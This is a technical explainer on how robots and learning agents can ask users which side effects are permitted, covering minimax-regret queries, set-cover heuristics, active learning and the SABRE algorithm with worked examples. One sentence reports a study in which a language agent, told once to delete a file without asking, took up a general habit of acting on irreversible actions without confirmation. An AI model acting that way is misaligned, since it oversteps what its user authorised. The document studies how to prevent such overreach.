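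Until then the robot treats an unknown feature as locked, so it behaves like the conservative agent in the corridor example. A linear program finds the best policy under this rule. Its variables $x(s,a)$ are the expected discounted number of times the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, an unscaled version of the occupancy measure in PCSE:

$$\max_{x \ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to}$$

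$$\sum_{a'} x(s',a') = \mathbb{1}[s'=s_0] + \gamma \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,P(s'|s,a) \ \text{ for every } s',$$

$$x(s,a) = 0 \ \text{ wherever a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.}$$

The first condition keeps the counts consistent by requiring that the robot be in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives from another state. The second rules out every state in which the robot has changed something without permission.

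This is a hard constraint that applies at every moment of the task, so a robot that isn't allowed to change a door can't open it, even if it closes it again afterwards. For environments with random outcomes, the 2020 paper suggests capping the expected time in unsafe states instead, which would make the constraint soft.

### Which features are worth asking about

In the papers' running example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. The next two go through an open door (door 1), push either box 1 or box 2 aside, and open door 2. The slowest goes around all the boxes and then opens door 2. The building also contains a third box and a third door, so there are seven features the user might care about.

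A *dominating policy* is the best policy for some division of the unknown features into free and locked. A feature is *relevant* if at least one dominating policy changes it. Box 3 and door 3 are not relevant, so the robot has no reason to ask about them. Whatever the answer, it would have a better route that changes neither.

Checking every combination of locked and unlocked features would take 128 linear programs for seven features. The 2018 algorithm, DomPolicies, builds its list of relevant features as it runs. It starts with nothing locked, finds the best route, adds the features that route changes to the list, and then tries locking combinations of the features on the list.

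| Locked | Best remaining route | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Across the carpet | Carpet |
| Carpet | Past box 1 | Box 1, door 2 |
| Carpet, box 1 | Past box 2 | Box 2, door 2 |
| Carpet, door 2 | None | |
| Carpet, boxes 1 and 2 | Around the boxes | Door 2 |

The four relevant features have 16 subsets, but the algorithm solves only these five linear programs because their results determine the other 11. For example, with the carpet locked, the best route goes past box 1, so locking box 2 as well doesn't change it. Locking the carpet and door 2 leaves no route, and locking more features can't produce one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh prove that DomPolicies finds every dominating policy, though in the worst case it needs a linear program for every subset of the relevant features.

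### Improving on a safe policy with one question

Suppose the robot has a safe route and may ask a single question about $k$ features, such as "May I move box 1, and may I open door 2?" The user answers for each feature. If the robot asks about the set $q$ and the features in $C$ are in fact free, the best it can then do is

$$u(q, C) = \max\{V^\pi : \pi \text{ changes no unknown feature outside } q \cap C\},$$

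where $V^\pi$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$, and $\pi$ also leaves all the known locked features alone. The *maximum regret* of a query is the most the robot could lose by asking it instead of some other query $q'$ of the same size:

$$MR(q) = \max_{q',\,C}\ \big[\,u(q', C) - u(q, C)\,\big].$$

The *minimax-regret query* is the one with the smallest maximum regret. To see how this works, take three carpets, $k=2$ and four routes:

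| Route | Carpets it crosses | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1 |
| C | 3 | −10 |
| D | None | −20 |

A greedy robot aims for the best route and asks about carpets 1 and 2. If both turn out to be locked and carpet 3 is free, it is left with route D, although asking about carpet 3 would have given it route C. The maximum regret of this query is 10. If the robot asks about carpets 1 and 3 instead, at worst it misses route A and takes B, a regret of 1. Asking about carpets 2 and 3 has a maximum regret of 20, because carpet 2 is useless without carpet 1. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's conference slides have an example with the same maximum regrets, 10 for the greedy query and 1 for the best.

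The minimax-regret criterion needs no probabilities, so it is useful when nobody knows how likely the user is to object. But it can select a poor question when those probabilities are known. If carpets 1 and 2 each have a 90% chance of being free and carpet 3 has only a 5% chance, the greedy question leads to an average reward of −2.09 and the minimax-regret question to −2.85.

Computing the regret directly would mean searching over all possible $q'$ and $C$. The robot can avoid this because the worst case always comes from one dominating policy that changes at most $k$ unknown features, with exactly those features free. It therefore only has to compare each such policy with the best it could do after its own question. The policy with the largest gap is the *adversarial policy* for that question. For the question about carpets 1 and 2, it is route C.

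Two further results reduce the number of questions the robot has to evaluate:

- **Sufficient features.** Take a set of at least $k$ features. If, for every $k$-feature question from the set, the adversarial policy changes only features in the set, the best question in the set is the best overall. Suppose there are 100 alternative routes of decreasing quality, each crossing its own carpet, and $k=2$. The adversarial policy for carpets 1 and 2 crosses carpet 3, the one for 1 and 3 crosses carpet 2, and the one for 2 and 3 crosses carpet 1. The first three carpets are therefore sufficient, and the robot evaluates 3 pairs instead of 4,950.
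- **Query dominance.** Suppose the robot has evaluated a question and found its adversarial policy. Another question can't have a lower maximum regret if, among the features this policy changes, it covers only ones that the first question already covered. In the example with four routes, asking about carpets 1 and 2 leaves route C as the adversarial policy, so the robot can skip every other question that omits carpet 3.

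Neither result helps on every map. Zhang, Durfee and Singh give a layout in which the adversarial policies together change every relevant feature, and their algorithm, MMRQ-k, has to evaluate all the pairs.

### The navigation experiments

The 2018 experiments use a 6 by 6 grid. The robot starts in the lower left corner, moves up, right or diagonally up and right, and has to reach a switch in the upper right corner. Ten carpets lie at random places. Carpeted cells have a cost of 0 and all other cells have a random cost between 0 and 1, so the lowest-cost route usually crosses carpets, but the robot isn't told in advance which ones it may dirty. The left column and top row never contain carpets, which guarantees a safe route. Zhang, Durfee and Singh ran 1,500 trials with different carpet positions.

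Each question gets a score from 0 (as good as the minimax-regret question) to 1 (no better than asking nothing). MMRQ-k always matched a brute-force search, as proved, and needed much less computation. The paper reports computation times for brute force only up to $k=3$.

The greedy heuristic in the comparison comes from a 2009 method for recommender systems. It repeatedly adds the features of whichever policy would reduce the regret most, which is faster than MMRQ-k. It often found the best question for small $k$, but did worse as $k$ grew. The gap was largest with $k=4$ and ten relevant features, which allow 210 different questions. When $k$ came close to the number of unknown features, even random questions did well, because few different questions were possible. Picking at random from the relevant features was also optimal whenever there were no more than $k$ of them, whereas picking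 from all the unknown features could waste part of the question on irrelevant ones.

These scores compare questions and don't measure how much reward was at stake. A question that scores 0.5 may leave the robot with a long detour or almost none. The heuristic's weakness also depends on the criterion. Zhang, Durfee and Singh repeated the comparison with average regret, giving each carpet the same probability of being free. MMRQ-k's questions were still better for moderate probabilities, but the greedy ones caught up as the probability approached 1. When the probability was very low, no question helped much.

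### Finding a first safe policy

The 2018 method measures regret against an initial safe route, so it doesn't apply when the robot has none. The aim also changes, because the robot must find any permitted way to do its task before it looks for the best one.

The 2020 paper adds a condition to the linear program that requires the robot to spend at least a set amount of expected discounted time in the goal states. Otherwise the robot could satisfy the constraint by standing still. The paper also gives each unknown feature a probability of being free and looks for the order of questioning that needs the fewest questions on average. The robot stops asking when it knows that enough features are free for it to have a safe policy, or that enough are locked for it to tell the user the task is impossible.

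No safe policy exists when every dominating policy changes at least one locked feature. In the 2020 version of the building, there is no way around the boxes, so the three dominating policies change {carpet}, {box 1, door 2} and {box 2, door 2} respectively. If the carpet and door 2 are locked, all three policies are ruled out.

For the first outcome, Zhang, Durfee and Singh borrow a concept from linear programming. A set of features is an *irreducible infeasible set* if, when all features outside it are free, the task is impossible with every feature in the set locked but possible with any one of them free. The building has two such sets, {carpet, door 2} and {carpet, box 1, box 2}. The robot has a safe policy as soon as it knows of a free feature in each. Knowing that the carpet is free is enough, since it belongs to both sets, and so is knowing that door 2 and box 1 are free.

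Each outcome is therefore a *set-cover problem*, in which one tries to pick a small number of items that include at least one member of every set in a collection. To find a safe policy, the robot needs free features that include at least one member of every irreducible infeasible set. To prove that none exists, it needs locked features that include at least one feature changed by each dominating policy. Unlike in ordinary set cover, the robot can't choose which features are free. It can only ask about them, and each answer may help solve either problem.

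The paper's formula for computing irreducible infeasible sets is narrower than its definition of them. The formula keeps only sets that share exactly one feature with each dominating policy. Suppose three routes cross carpets 1 and 2, carpets 2 and 3, and carpets 1 and 3. Locking any two carpets blocks all three routes, so each pair is an irreducible infeasible set. But each pair shares two features with one of the routes, so the formula finds no sets. A program that used the formula would report that a safe policy exists before asking any questions, and the linear program would then fail to find one. An implementation should use the definition instead of the formula.

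### The order of questions

Zhang, Durfee and Singh use an example with three features to show that the obvious strategy can be wasteful. Two routes go through the same door, then one crosses the left carpet and the other crosses the right carpet. The door has a 0.5 probability of being free, and each carpet has a 0.6 probability.

The obvious strategy pursues the policy most likely to be safe and asks first about the feature in it that is most likely to be free. Both routes have a probability of 0.3, so the robot picks one, say the left, and asks about its carpet:

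- If the left carpet is free (0.6), it asks about the door, and either answer settles the matter. That takes two questions.
- If the left carpet is locked (0.4), it asks about the right one. A second "locked" (0.4) ends the search after two questions. If the right carpet is free (0.6), the robot still has to ask about the door, which makes three.

The average is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times (0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 3) = 2.24$ questions.

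It is better to ask about the door first, although it is the feature least likely to be free. If the door is locked, the task is impossible and the robot stops after one question. If it is free, the robot asks about one carpet, and about the other only if the first is locked. The average is $1 + 0.5 \times (1 + 0.4) = 1.7$ questions.

Finding the best order in general takes time that grows as $3^n$ with the number $n$ of relevant features, since each can be free, locked or unknown at any stage. The paper therefore proposes two heuristics that choose only the next question. The *set-cover heuristic* scores a feature with probability $p$ of being free as

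$$h = p \times (\text{share of infeasible sets containing it}) + (1-p) \times (\text{share of dominating policies changing it}),$$

counting only the sets and policies that earlier answers have not already dealt with. The door belongs to one of the two infeasible sets, {door} and {left carpet, right carpet}, and both policies change it, so it scores $0.5 \times \tfrac12 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75$. Each carpet scores $0.6 \times \tfrac12 + 0.4 \times \tfrac12 = 0.5$. The heuristic asks about the door, which is the best first question.

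The first heuristic can choose a poor question when one outcome is much more likely than the other. With probabilities of 0.9 for the door and 0.1 for each carpet, it still scores the door higher (0.55 against 0.5), and starting with the door takes 2.71 questions on average. Starting with the carpets takes only 2.09, because the task is probably impossible and asking about them is the quickest way to prove it. The second heuristic, called the *inverse coverage ratio*, starts with a carpet. It estimates how many questions would remain after each possible answer, weighting the two set-cover problems by the probability that each is the one the robot can complete. It scores 3.3 for the door and 1.2 for a carpet, where lower is better.

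Both heuristics rely on adaptive submodularity, which here means that a question's expected progress on either set-cover problem never increases as the robot receives more answers. If the robot knew in advance which problem it could complete, a known theorem would guarantee that always asking the question with the most expected progress is close to optimal. The robot doesn't know this, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and the paper leaves a bound for the combined problem to future work.

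### How close the heuristics come

The experiments again use a 6 by 6 grid, with five random walls and 10, 12 or 14 carpets, any of which may block the way to the switch. Over 200 trials for each setting, both heuristics needed almost as few questions as the optimal strategy, and fewer than the simpler rules. With 14 carpets, the optimal strategy took about 41 seconds of computation per question, and the heuristics took far less. Of the two heuristics, the inverse coverage ratio came slightly closer to the optimal number of questions but took slightly longer to compute than set cover.

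The savings were fractions of a question, because even the simple rules needed only about three questions on average. The simple rules' weakness appeared when Zhang, Durfee and Singh varied how likely the carpets were to be free. A rule that aimed only to find a safe policy did well when most carpets were likely to be free, and one that aimed only to prove that no safe policy existed did well when most were likely to be locked. A rule that maximised the probability of settling whether a safe policy existed looked competitive at first but did much worse in some ranges of probability. The two proposed heuristics did well across all the ranges.

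On a 10 by 10 grid with 40 carpets and 20 walls, the robot could not list all the dominating policies and infeasible sets. It stopped searching after five seconds and chose its questions from the incomplete lists, using the linear program to check whether it had finished. The inverse coverage ratio again came closest to the ideal, here an oracle given all the answers beforehand.

The 2020 method does not account for how good a safe policy is, so it may stop at a slow route when one more answer would have made a fast one available. The paper recommends using the 2018 method next if the user is still willing to answer questions, and suggests a search biased towards valuable policies as future work.

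A wrong probability leads only to extra questions, since the robot still changes nothing without permission. A wrong answer can lead to a violation.

### Correct and independent answers

Both papers assume that the user always answers correctly. If a route depends on three "free" answers and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the route breaks a constraint about 6% of the time. A wrong "locked" answer can make the robot abandon a task it could have done. Neither algorithm repeats a question or checks one answer against another. People's attention to such requests varies. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners' scrutiny of permission requests ranged from careful review to blanket approval.

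The second assumption is that an answer about one feature gives no information about the others. A user who won't let the robot move box 1 may well object to moving box 2, and assuming independence then makes the robot ask an unnecessary question. Zhang, Durfee and Singh reply that where a link is certain, for example if the boxes are either all free or all locked, the robot can ask about only one. This doesn't work when the link is only probable. The 2020 method could in principle use a joint probability over features, but its two scores would need new formulas.

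Wrongly assuming independence is the safer mistake, because it leads to extra questions rather than violations. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gives an example of the opposite mistake: a language agent told to delete a single file without asking recorded a general preference for acting without confirmation, even when the action is irreversible.

Permission can also depend on circumstances. A user may not mind an interior door being open as long as the outer doors stay shut, or may accept any open door if the robot closes it by the end. The 2018 paper handles the second case by adding a *revertible* category, which gives the robot more possible questions. In a test with two questions allowed, the robot using the greedy heuristic asked whether door 2 was locked and whether it was revertible. With MMRQ-k, it asked about door 2 and the carpet, since closing a door takes only one extra step and the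 carpet matters more.

### Features that both sides understand

The robot can ask only about features in its model. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians because its model does not include the harm of driving fast through puddles. The car's model does not classify wet pedestrians as free, locked or unknown, so a rule that treats unknown features as locked doesn't protect them.

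The user also has to understand a feature in the same way as the robot. "May I open door 2?" leaves it unclear whether the door may stay open, and for how long. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that finding representations people can interpret when a robot queries them is largely an open problem. They add that feedback can be costly, biased or delayed. Software assistants face a similar difficulty. The options "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" and "Never" in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) resemble free, unknown and locked, but the study has separate questions about deleting obvious junk on request and deleting an old record unprompted.

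### Computation

DomPolicies has to check at most 16 subsets when there are four relevant features, and at most about 1.1 trillion when there are 40. The main benefit of identifying irrelevant features is that they can be left out of this count, but a cluttered home could easily have 40 relevant ones.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh argue that the search for questions can be approximate without making the robot unsafe. DomPolicies only computes what the robot would do under various answers. The policy the robot carries out comes from a separate calculation that rules out changing any feature still locked or unknown. An incomplete search therefore makes the questions worse but does not cause violations. In their 2018 paper, they suggest skipping policies that would change more unknown features than the robot can ask about, or merging features that always go together. The argument is sound as long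 as the robot can solve the linear program for that final policy exactly. In large environments the program becomes intractable, and they concede in the same paper that approximate methods may lose the safety guarantee.

MMRQ-k fared less well in a later comparison. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) ran it on grids from 3 by 3 to 12 by 12 with every feature unknown, and it solved none of them within 30 minutes. They attribute this to the exponential number of dominating policies. But with one unknown feature per cell, a 3 by 3 grid would have at most 512 subsets of features, which a linear-program solver should get through well within 30 minutes. The failure on the smallest grids may therefore also be due to how they encoded the features.

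### Using the instructions as evidence

Mechergui and Sreedharan's method needs fewer questions than the number of unknowns suggests, because it treats the user's reward function as evidence. The user wrote that function while imagining how the robot would behave. If any optimal policy in the environment as the user imagined it would visit a state, that state can't be forbidden, or the user would have written a different reward function. States that no such policy visits may be forbidden, and the user may want the robot to reach states that every such policy visits.

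The robot then looks for a policy in the real environment that avoids every state of the first kind and visits every state of the second. If none exists, a linear program identifies the states that prevent it, and the robot asks "Do I need to avoid this?" or "Do I need to visit this?" Across five kinds of grid, the method averaged between 1.4 and about 14 questions and took less than four minutes per task. A simplified version of inverse reward design, an older method that infers the intended reward from the stated one, used no questions and usually violated at least one expectation.

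The saving depends on knowing how the user pictures the environment, which Mechergui and Sreedharan assume the robot has already learned. If the robot is wrong about this, it may count a forbidden state as permitted and never ask about it. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's robot avoids that risk because it treats nothing as permitted until someone says it is.

### When every route has a side effect

If every route changes something locked, the 2020 robot stops and reports that it can't do the task safely. Stopping is right when the locked object is a vase but excessive when it is a rug. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) points out that a user may prefer a little dirt to a robot that takes ten times as long. It also objects that the earlier methods need prior knowledge of which side effects are possible. Its robot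 learns a penalty for side effects from feedback, then acts to keep that penalty as low as possible without giving up more than a set amount of task reward, called the *slack*. Because the task comes first, the method is restricted to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) extends this approach by having the robot choose how to ask as well as what to ask about. Its options include asking the user to approve an action, correct it, rank two actions or give a demonstration. The robot groups similar states and asks most often in the groups where earlier feedback contradicted its predictions. It picks a format based on how much it has learned from that format, how much effort the format takes and how likely the user is to respond. In four simulated environments, the method matched or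 beat the alternatives at avoiding side effects. Corrections were the most informative single format, but they require someone to watch the robot continuously.

Anand and Saisubramanian's robot initially assumes that none of its actions has side effects, the reverse of the rule that unknown means locked. This lets it act from the start, but it treats any harm as permitted until someone tells it otherwise. Anand and Saisubramanian also assume that feedback is immediate and accurate, and they leave user studies to future work.

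A direct question may not be the best way to find out what somebody permits, although both Michigan papers assume it is. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) compared ways for an AI planner to learn which plans a user would accept. Its score combined the share of considered plans that were acceptable with the share of acceptable plans that were considered. Two methods that showed users concrete plans outside the current specification scored 15.0 and 12.3, while asking questions before planning scored 5.3 and revising the specification without the user scored 3.5. Most of the gain came from users' first few reactions. The equivalent for the robot in the building would be to show the user the route across the carpet and the dirt it would leave, instead of asking whether the carpet is free.

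## Asking where constraint hypotheses disagree: the SABRE algorithm

Zhang, Durfee and Singh's robot learns about one feature from each answer. A robot can learn more from an answer if it knows how permitted and forbidden situations are related. For example, if it knows that a floor is safe up to some point and forbidden beyond it, an answer of "safe" for the halfway mark shows that everything before the mark is also safe, so the robot doesn't need to ask about it. SABRE (Safe Binary-feedback Reinforcement learning) asks only about actions whose safety it can't determine from earlier answers. It finds these actions by exploring, and takes only actions that it can already show to be safe.

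### The region of disagreement

SABRE builds on *active learning*, in which the learner chooses the examples for which it wants labels. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, proposed a simple rule for choosing them. The learner keeps the version space $V$ and checks, for each new example $x$, whether two surviving hypotheses give it different labels. The examples for which this happens form the *region of disagreement*,

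$$\mathrm{DIS}(V) = \{x : h(x) \ne h'(x) \text{ for some } h, h' \in V\}.$$

The learner requests a label only inside this region, because outside it all the surviving hypotheses agree and a label could not eliminate any of them. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) states the principle as "never request a label that can be deduced from information already obtained". This algorithm is called CAL, after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner.

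Suppose that positions on a line are safe up to an unknown threshold. The learner knows that 0.2 is safe and 0.9 is forbidden, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in between. The region of disagreement is then the whole gap, which is 0.7 long. Here is how much of it remains in doubt after eight labels:

| Where the learner requests its eight labels | Average length still in doubt |
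|---|---|
| At random points in the original gap | 0.14 |
| At random points, skipping any that earlier labels settle (CAL) | 0.027 |
| At the midpoint of what is still in doubt | 0.0027 |

With $n$ labels at random points, the average length in doubt is $0.7 \times 2/(n+2)$, so random labelling needs 510 labels to reduce it as much as eight midpoint labels do. Most of those 510 labels are at points whose safety the learner could have deduced.

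CAL avoids this waste but has to draw random points until one lands in the shrinking region. In this example the average number of draws doubles with each label, reaching 128 for the eighth. The rule therefore suits problems where examples are plentiful but labelling them is laborious. Cohn and colleagues mention speech recognition as one such problem.

The midpoint is the best question because either answer eliminates half the version space. In more complicated classes, such a question is hard to compute. Two years before the CAL paper, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky's *Query by Committee* suggested an approximation. It trains a committee of learners on the same labels, each a random member of the version space, and asks about an input on which they split evenly. As the committee grows, each query comes closer to halving the version space, which would give exactly one bit of information. *Information,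 Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) proved that a committee of two is enough for the error to fall exponentially with the number of queries, provided that the information per query stays above some positive minimum.

### Yes-or-no answers compared with measurements

The gap in the example is wide because the labels are binary. Suppose instead that the learner could measure a constraint function $g$ that it knows to be linear, with positions permitted where $g \le 0$. If it measures −0.3 at position 0.2 and 0.4 at position 0.9, the line through these values crosses zero at 0.5, which is the exact threshold. Noisy measurements would leave a narrow range of possible thresholds around 0.5. With noise-free binary labels at the same two positions, any threshold between them remains possible.

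People can rarely give such measurements. The owner of a cleaning robot can say whether it may drive over an electrical cord, but not that doing so scores 0.4. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2023) presents SABRE, an algorithm designed to learn from such yes-or-no answers. It is also meant to ask as few questions as possible, and to ask them between cleaning runs so that the owner doesn't have to watch the robot.

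### How SABRE works

In SABRE, a hypothesis labels each action in each state as safe or forbidden. The constraint is hard and applies during and after training. The robot starts with a fallback policy known to be safe, such as staying where it is.

A policy is *certified* if every surviving hypothesis permits all its actions, or if it is the fallback. A state is *disputed* if the hypotheses disagree about at least one action there. SABRE then repeats these steps:

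1. Compute the set of certified policies, and hold this set fixed for one *epoch*.
2. Replace the task's reward with a reward of 1 for each disputed state and 0 for every other state. Use any suitable reinforcement learning method to find the certified policy that collects the most.
3. Follow that policy for $m$ episodes and record the states it reaches.
4. Between episodes, have the expert label the disputed actions in those states, and eliminate the hypotheses that the labels contradict.
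5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then start a new epoch with the enlarged set of certified policies.

After the last epoch, SABRE restores the task's reward and looks for the best certified policy. Like SABRE, BEAR replaces the reward to send the agent where it can learn, but BEAR's agent takes forbidden actions on the way. SABRE's robot can learn about a forbidden action without taking it, because the expert labels all the disputed actions in a recorded state.

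The algorithm needs a practical way to tell whether an action is in dispute. In the simplest class of hypotheses, a weighted sum of features gives each action a score, which is positive for safe actions and negative for forbidden ones. One linear program finds the highest score that any weights consistent with the labels could give the action, and another finds the lowest. If the highest is above zero and the lowest is below, the hypotheses disagree. The test in the paper's appendix also counts an action as disputed if just one of the two scores is zero. Setting every weight to zero satisfies all the conditions in these programs, so that test would put practically every action in dispute, including those the labels already show to be safe or forbidden. Requiring one score above zero and the other below avoids this problem.

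### Why asking only when stuck gives no guarantee

A simpler robot would pursue the task's reward with certified actions, and switch to the fallback and ask the expert whenever it reached a disputed state. Bennett and colleagues explain what this strategy lacks by bounding the loss from caution.

Let $H$ be the number of steps in an episode, with a reward of at most 1 per step. Let $U$ be the highest probability with which any truly safe policy meets a disputed state during an episode. Take the best safe policy and alter it so that the robot switches to the fallback whenever it meets a disputed state. The altered policy is certified, and it differs from the original only in episodes that meet such a state. Those episodes can lose at most $H$, so

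$$\text{loss from caution} \le H\,U .$$

With 20 steps and $U = 0.01$, the loss is at most 0.2. A learner therefore has to make $U$ small, but the simpler robot does nothing specifically to reduce it. Suppose the robot has a certified route worth 1, and a route worth 3 leads through a disputed door. Walking to the door brings no reward, and under its current rules the robot would have to stop there. Once its policy settles on the certified route, the robot has no reason to go to the door. Since it asks only when it gets stuck, it never asks about the door.

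The number of questions this robot asks is also hard to bound. The standard analysis of CAL assumes that examples come from a fixed distribution, but the robot's policy changes as it learns, which changes the mix of states it meets. SABRE keeps the policy fixed while it collects each batch of states, so Bennett and colleagues can apply the standard analysis to each batch.

### Why there are two loops

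$U$ covers every truly safe policy, but the robot may follow only the certified ones. For example, if three rooms are in a row and each doorway is initially in dispute, the robot can reach the first doorway in the first epoch but can't go through it. Once the expert has labelled that doorway safe, policies that enter the first room are certified, and the robot can reach the second doorway. The outer loop repeats this expansion. After $h$ epochs, the robot has almost certainly settled the first $h$ actions of any safe policy, so $H$ epochs are enough.

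The inner loop handles the states the robot can reach during one epoch. Each round roughly halves the chosen policy's chance of reaching a disputed state, unless that chance is already negligible. Other policies may visit different states, so the robot repeats the process until no policy in the set is likely to reach a disputed one. The proof would not work if newly certified policies joined the set after every label, because the set the robot had to cover would keep changing. Bennett and colleagues suspect that a single loop would be enough with a better analysis.

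### The theorem and the disagreement coefficient

The safety guarantee does not depend on chance. If the true constraint is in the hypothesis class and the labels are correct, the true constraint always survives, so it permits every certified policy. The guarantee about performance is probabilistic. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy earns within $\eta$ of the best safe one. Leaving out $\delta$ and logarithmic factors other than the one shown, the numbers of episodes and labels are at most of order

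$$n_{\text{episodes}} \lesssim \frac{H^4 d_\Pi d_\theta^2 d_{VC}}{\eta} + H d_\Pi\, n_{\text{Alg}}, \qquad n_{\text{labels}} \lesssim A H^2 d_\Pi d_\theta^2 d_{VC} \log(1/\eta).$$

Here $A$ is the number of actions, and $n_{\text{Alg}}$ is the number of episodes that the chosen reinforcement learning method needs to come within about $\eta/H^2$ of the best policy. The *policy-cover dimension* $d_\Pi$ measures how many policies it takes to reach everything that any policy in a given set can reach. In a finite environment, it is at most the number of states. The *VC dimension* $d_{VC}$ is the largest number of points that the hypothesis class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds on a line, because a threshold can't label the left of two points forbidden and the right one safe.

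The *disagreement coefficient* $d_\theta$ measures how much of the space is still in dispute among hypotheses that are all nearly right. Take every hypothesis that differs from the truth on at most a fraction $r$ of examples, find the fraction of examples on which any two of them disagree, and divide by $r$. The coefficient is the largest value this ratio can take:

$$\theta = \sup_{r>0} \frac{P\big(\mathrm{DIS}(B(f^*, r))\big)}{r},$$

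where $f^*$ is the true constraint and $B(f^*, r)$ is the set of hypotheses within $r$ of it. For thresholds on a line with examples spread evenly, the nearly right hypotheses lie within $r$ on either side of the truth. They disagree over a stretch of length $2r$, so the coefficient is 2.

The coefficient can also be very large. Suppose that a floor has 100 tiles, and that either none is forbidden or exactly one is. If none is, each of the other hypotheses is wrong about only 1% of the floor, but together they disagree with the truth on every tile. The coefficient is therefore 100, and the robot has to ask about all 100 tiles to rule out a forbidden one. According to *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024), CAL needs exponentially fewer labels than a learner that labels everything if the coefficient is finite.

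As the target error $\eta$ shrinks, the number of labels SABRE needs grows far more slowly than the number of episodes. Reducing $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the first term for episodes by 100. With UCB-VI, a standard learning method for small finite environments, the total number of episodes grows as $1/\eta^2$, a 10,000-fold increase. The number of labels triples according to the formula, or grows about ninefold with a second factor of $\log(1/\eta)$ that appears in the proof. The robot uses most of its episodes to learn to reach disputed states and to check that few remain, much as CAL draws many examples for each label.

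Doubling the task length $H$ multiplies the upper bound on labels by 4 and, with UCB-VI, the upper bound on episodes by 256. The true numbers may be much smaller, but the robot still has to be able to run many practice episodes easily.

### The experiment

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a small simulated environment with five steps per episode and four actions. The agent receives noisy observations of 21 underlying states. One path gives a reward of 0.2 for each of the first four steps and 2 for the last, so the best possible return is 2.8. Another path gives a reward of −1 per step, but the features that determine safety vary more along it, so labels there are more informative. At each step on either path, one action is forbidden and one is known to be safe but leads to a path that gives no reward.

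Each run lasted 7,000 episodes. SABRE spent the first 5,500 looking for disputed states, the next 1,000 optimising reward and the last 500 following the resulting policy. Over five runs, it reached a nearly optimal return and took no forbidden actions. It requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered, which is about 70 labels if only the actions it took count as encountered, or about 280 if all four actions in each state count. Without safety conditions, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning method inside SABRE, reached a similar return but took many forbidden actions.

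The absence of violations confirms that the program worked as designed. It doesn't test the premises, because the researchers built the environment so that the true constraint was in the hypothesis class and the labels were always correct. The near-optimal return is more informative, because the theorem doesn't cover it. PPO lacks the kind of guarantee the theorem requires, and the experiment used far less exploration than the proof requires. It ran one round of the inner loop in each epoch, while the proof requires up to 2,184 for 21 states, five steps and a target error of 0.1.

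The paper's appendix tests the simpler strategy, in which the robot pursues reward with certified actions and has the disputed states it happens to meet labelled in batches. This did almost as well as SABRE and avoided the negative rewards that SABRE collected while exploring. SABRE's clearest advantage was in one setting, where it reached a return of 1.9 with about 70 labels, the fewest of any version tested. This only modestly supports exploring on purpose, because the researchers designed the environment so that the less rewarding path would teach the robot more. Bennett and colleagues leave open whether the simpler strategy has its own guarantee or fails in some cases. The disputed door example suggests that it can fail when nothing on the way to a disputed state earns any reward.

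### If the true constraint is outside the class

Suppose a cable lies across the floor between 0.3 and 0.35, and the robot's hypotheses all have the form "safe up to a threshold". If the expert labels 0.55 safe, the robot certifies everything up to 0.55, including the cable. No hypothesis in its class allows a forbidden strip inside a safe stretch, so all the remaining hypotheses agree that the cable is safe, and the robot drives over it without asking the expert. Bennett and colleagues call this dependence on the hypothesis class a major limitation.

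Enlarging the class protects against such surprises but makes each label less useful. Some classes are so flexible that they can fit any pattern of labels. Labelling one point then never settles the label of another, so every point stays in dispute until it is labelled. Bennett and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum margin between safe and forbidden points, which restores some generalisation but is an assumption about the true constraint.

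Neural networks have a related problem, because nobody can list all the networks that fit a set of labels. The region where a single network is uncertain is not a safe substitute for the region of disagreement. In an example from Cohn and colleagues, a network that had seen no positive examples from one of two target areas was confident that the area contained none, and ten rounds of queries all went to the other area. Cohn and colleagues instead maintain two networks that fit the labels, one as inclusive as possible and the other as exclusive as possible, and query where the two differ. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) presents NeuralCAL, a version of CAL for neural networks, and bounds the number of labels it needs to reach a target rate of classification error. SABRE needs a stronger guarantee, because a network that is right 99% of the time can still certify a forbidden action.

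### If there is no safe fallback

SABRE needs a fallback that works from every state the robot may reach, since a certified policy may switch to it at any moment. Stopping is a suitable fallback for a cleaning robot almost anywhere, but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. Bennett and colleagues also suggest ending the episode early or handing control to an expert, though the latter requires a person on standby, which SABRE was meant to avoid.

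Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto try to remove this requirement in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*. Without a fallback, an agent can take a permitted action and reach a state where every action is forbidden, so it has to look further ahead. Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, assumes a limit on how abruptly safety can change from one state to the next, and picks actions that should leave it a safe way to continue. In their experiments, it took no unsafe actions and earned 76% of an unconstrained agent's reward. A version that checked only the current step earned 86% but took 3.3 unsafe actions on average. Looking further ahead often makes LoBiSaRL too cautious.

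### If the expert can label only visited states

SABRE can ask only about states it has already observed. This restriction is realistic when a state is a camera image, because the robot can't show the expert a picture of a room it hasn't entered. But it also prevents the robot from immediately asking the best question.

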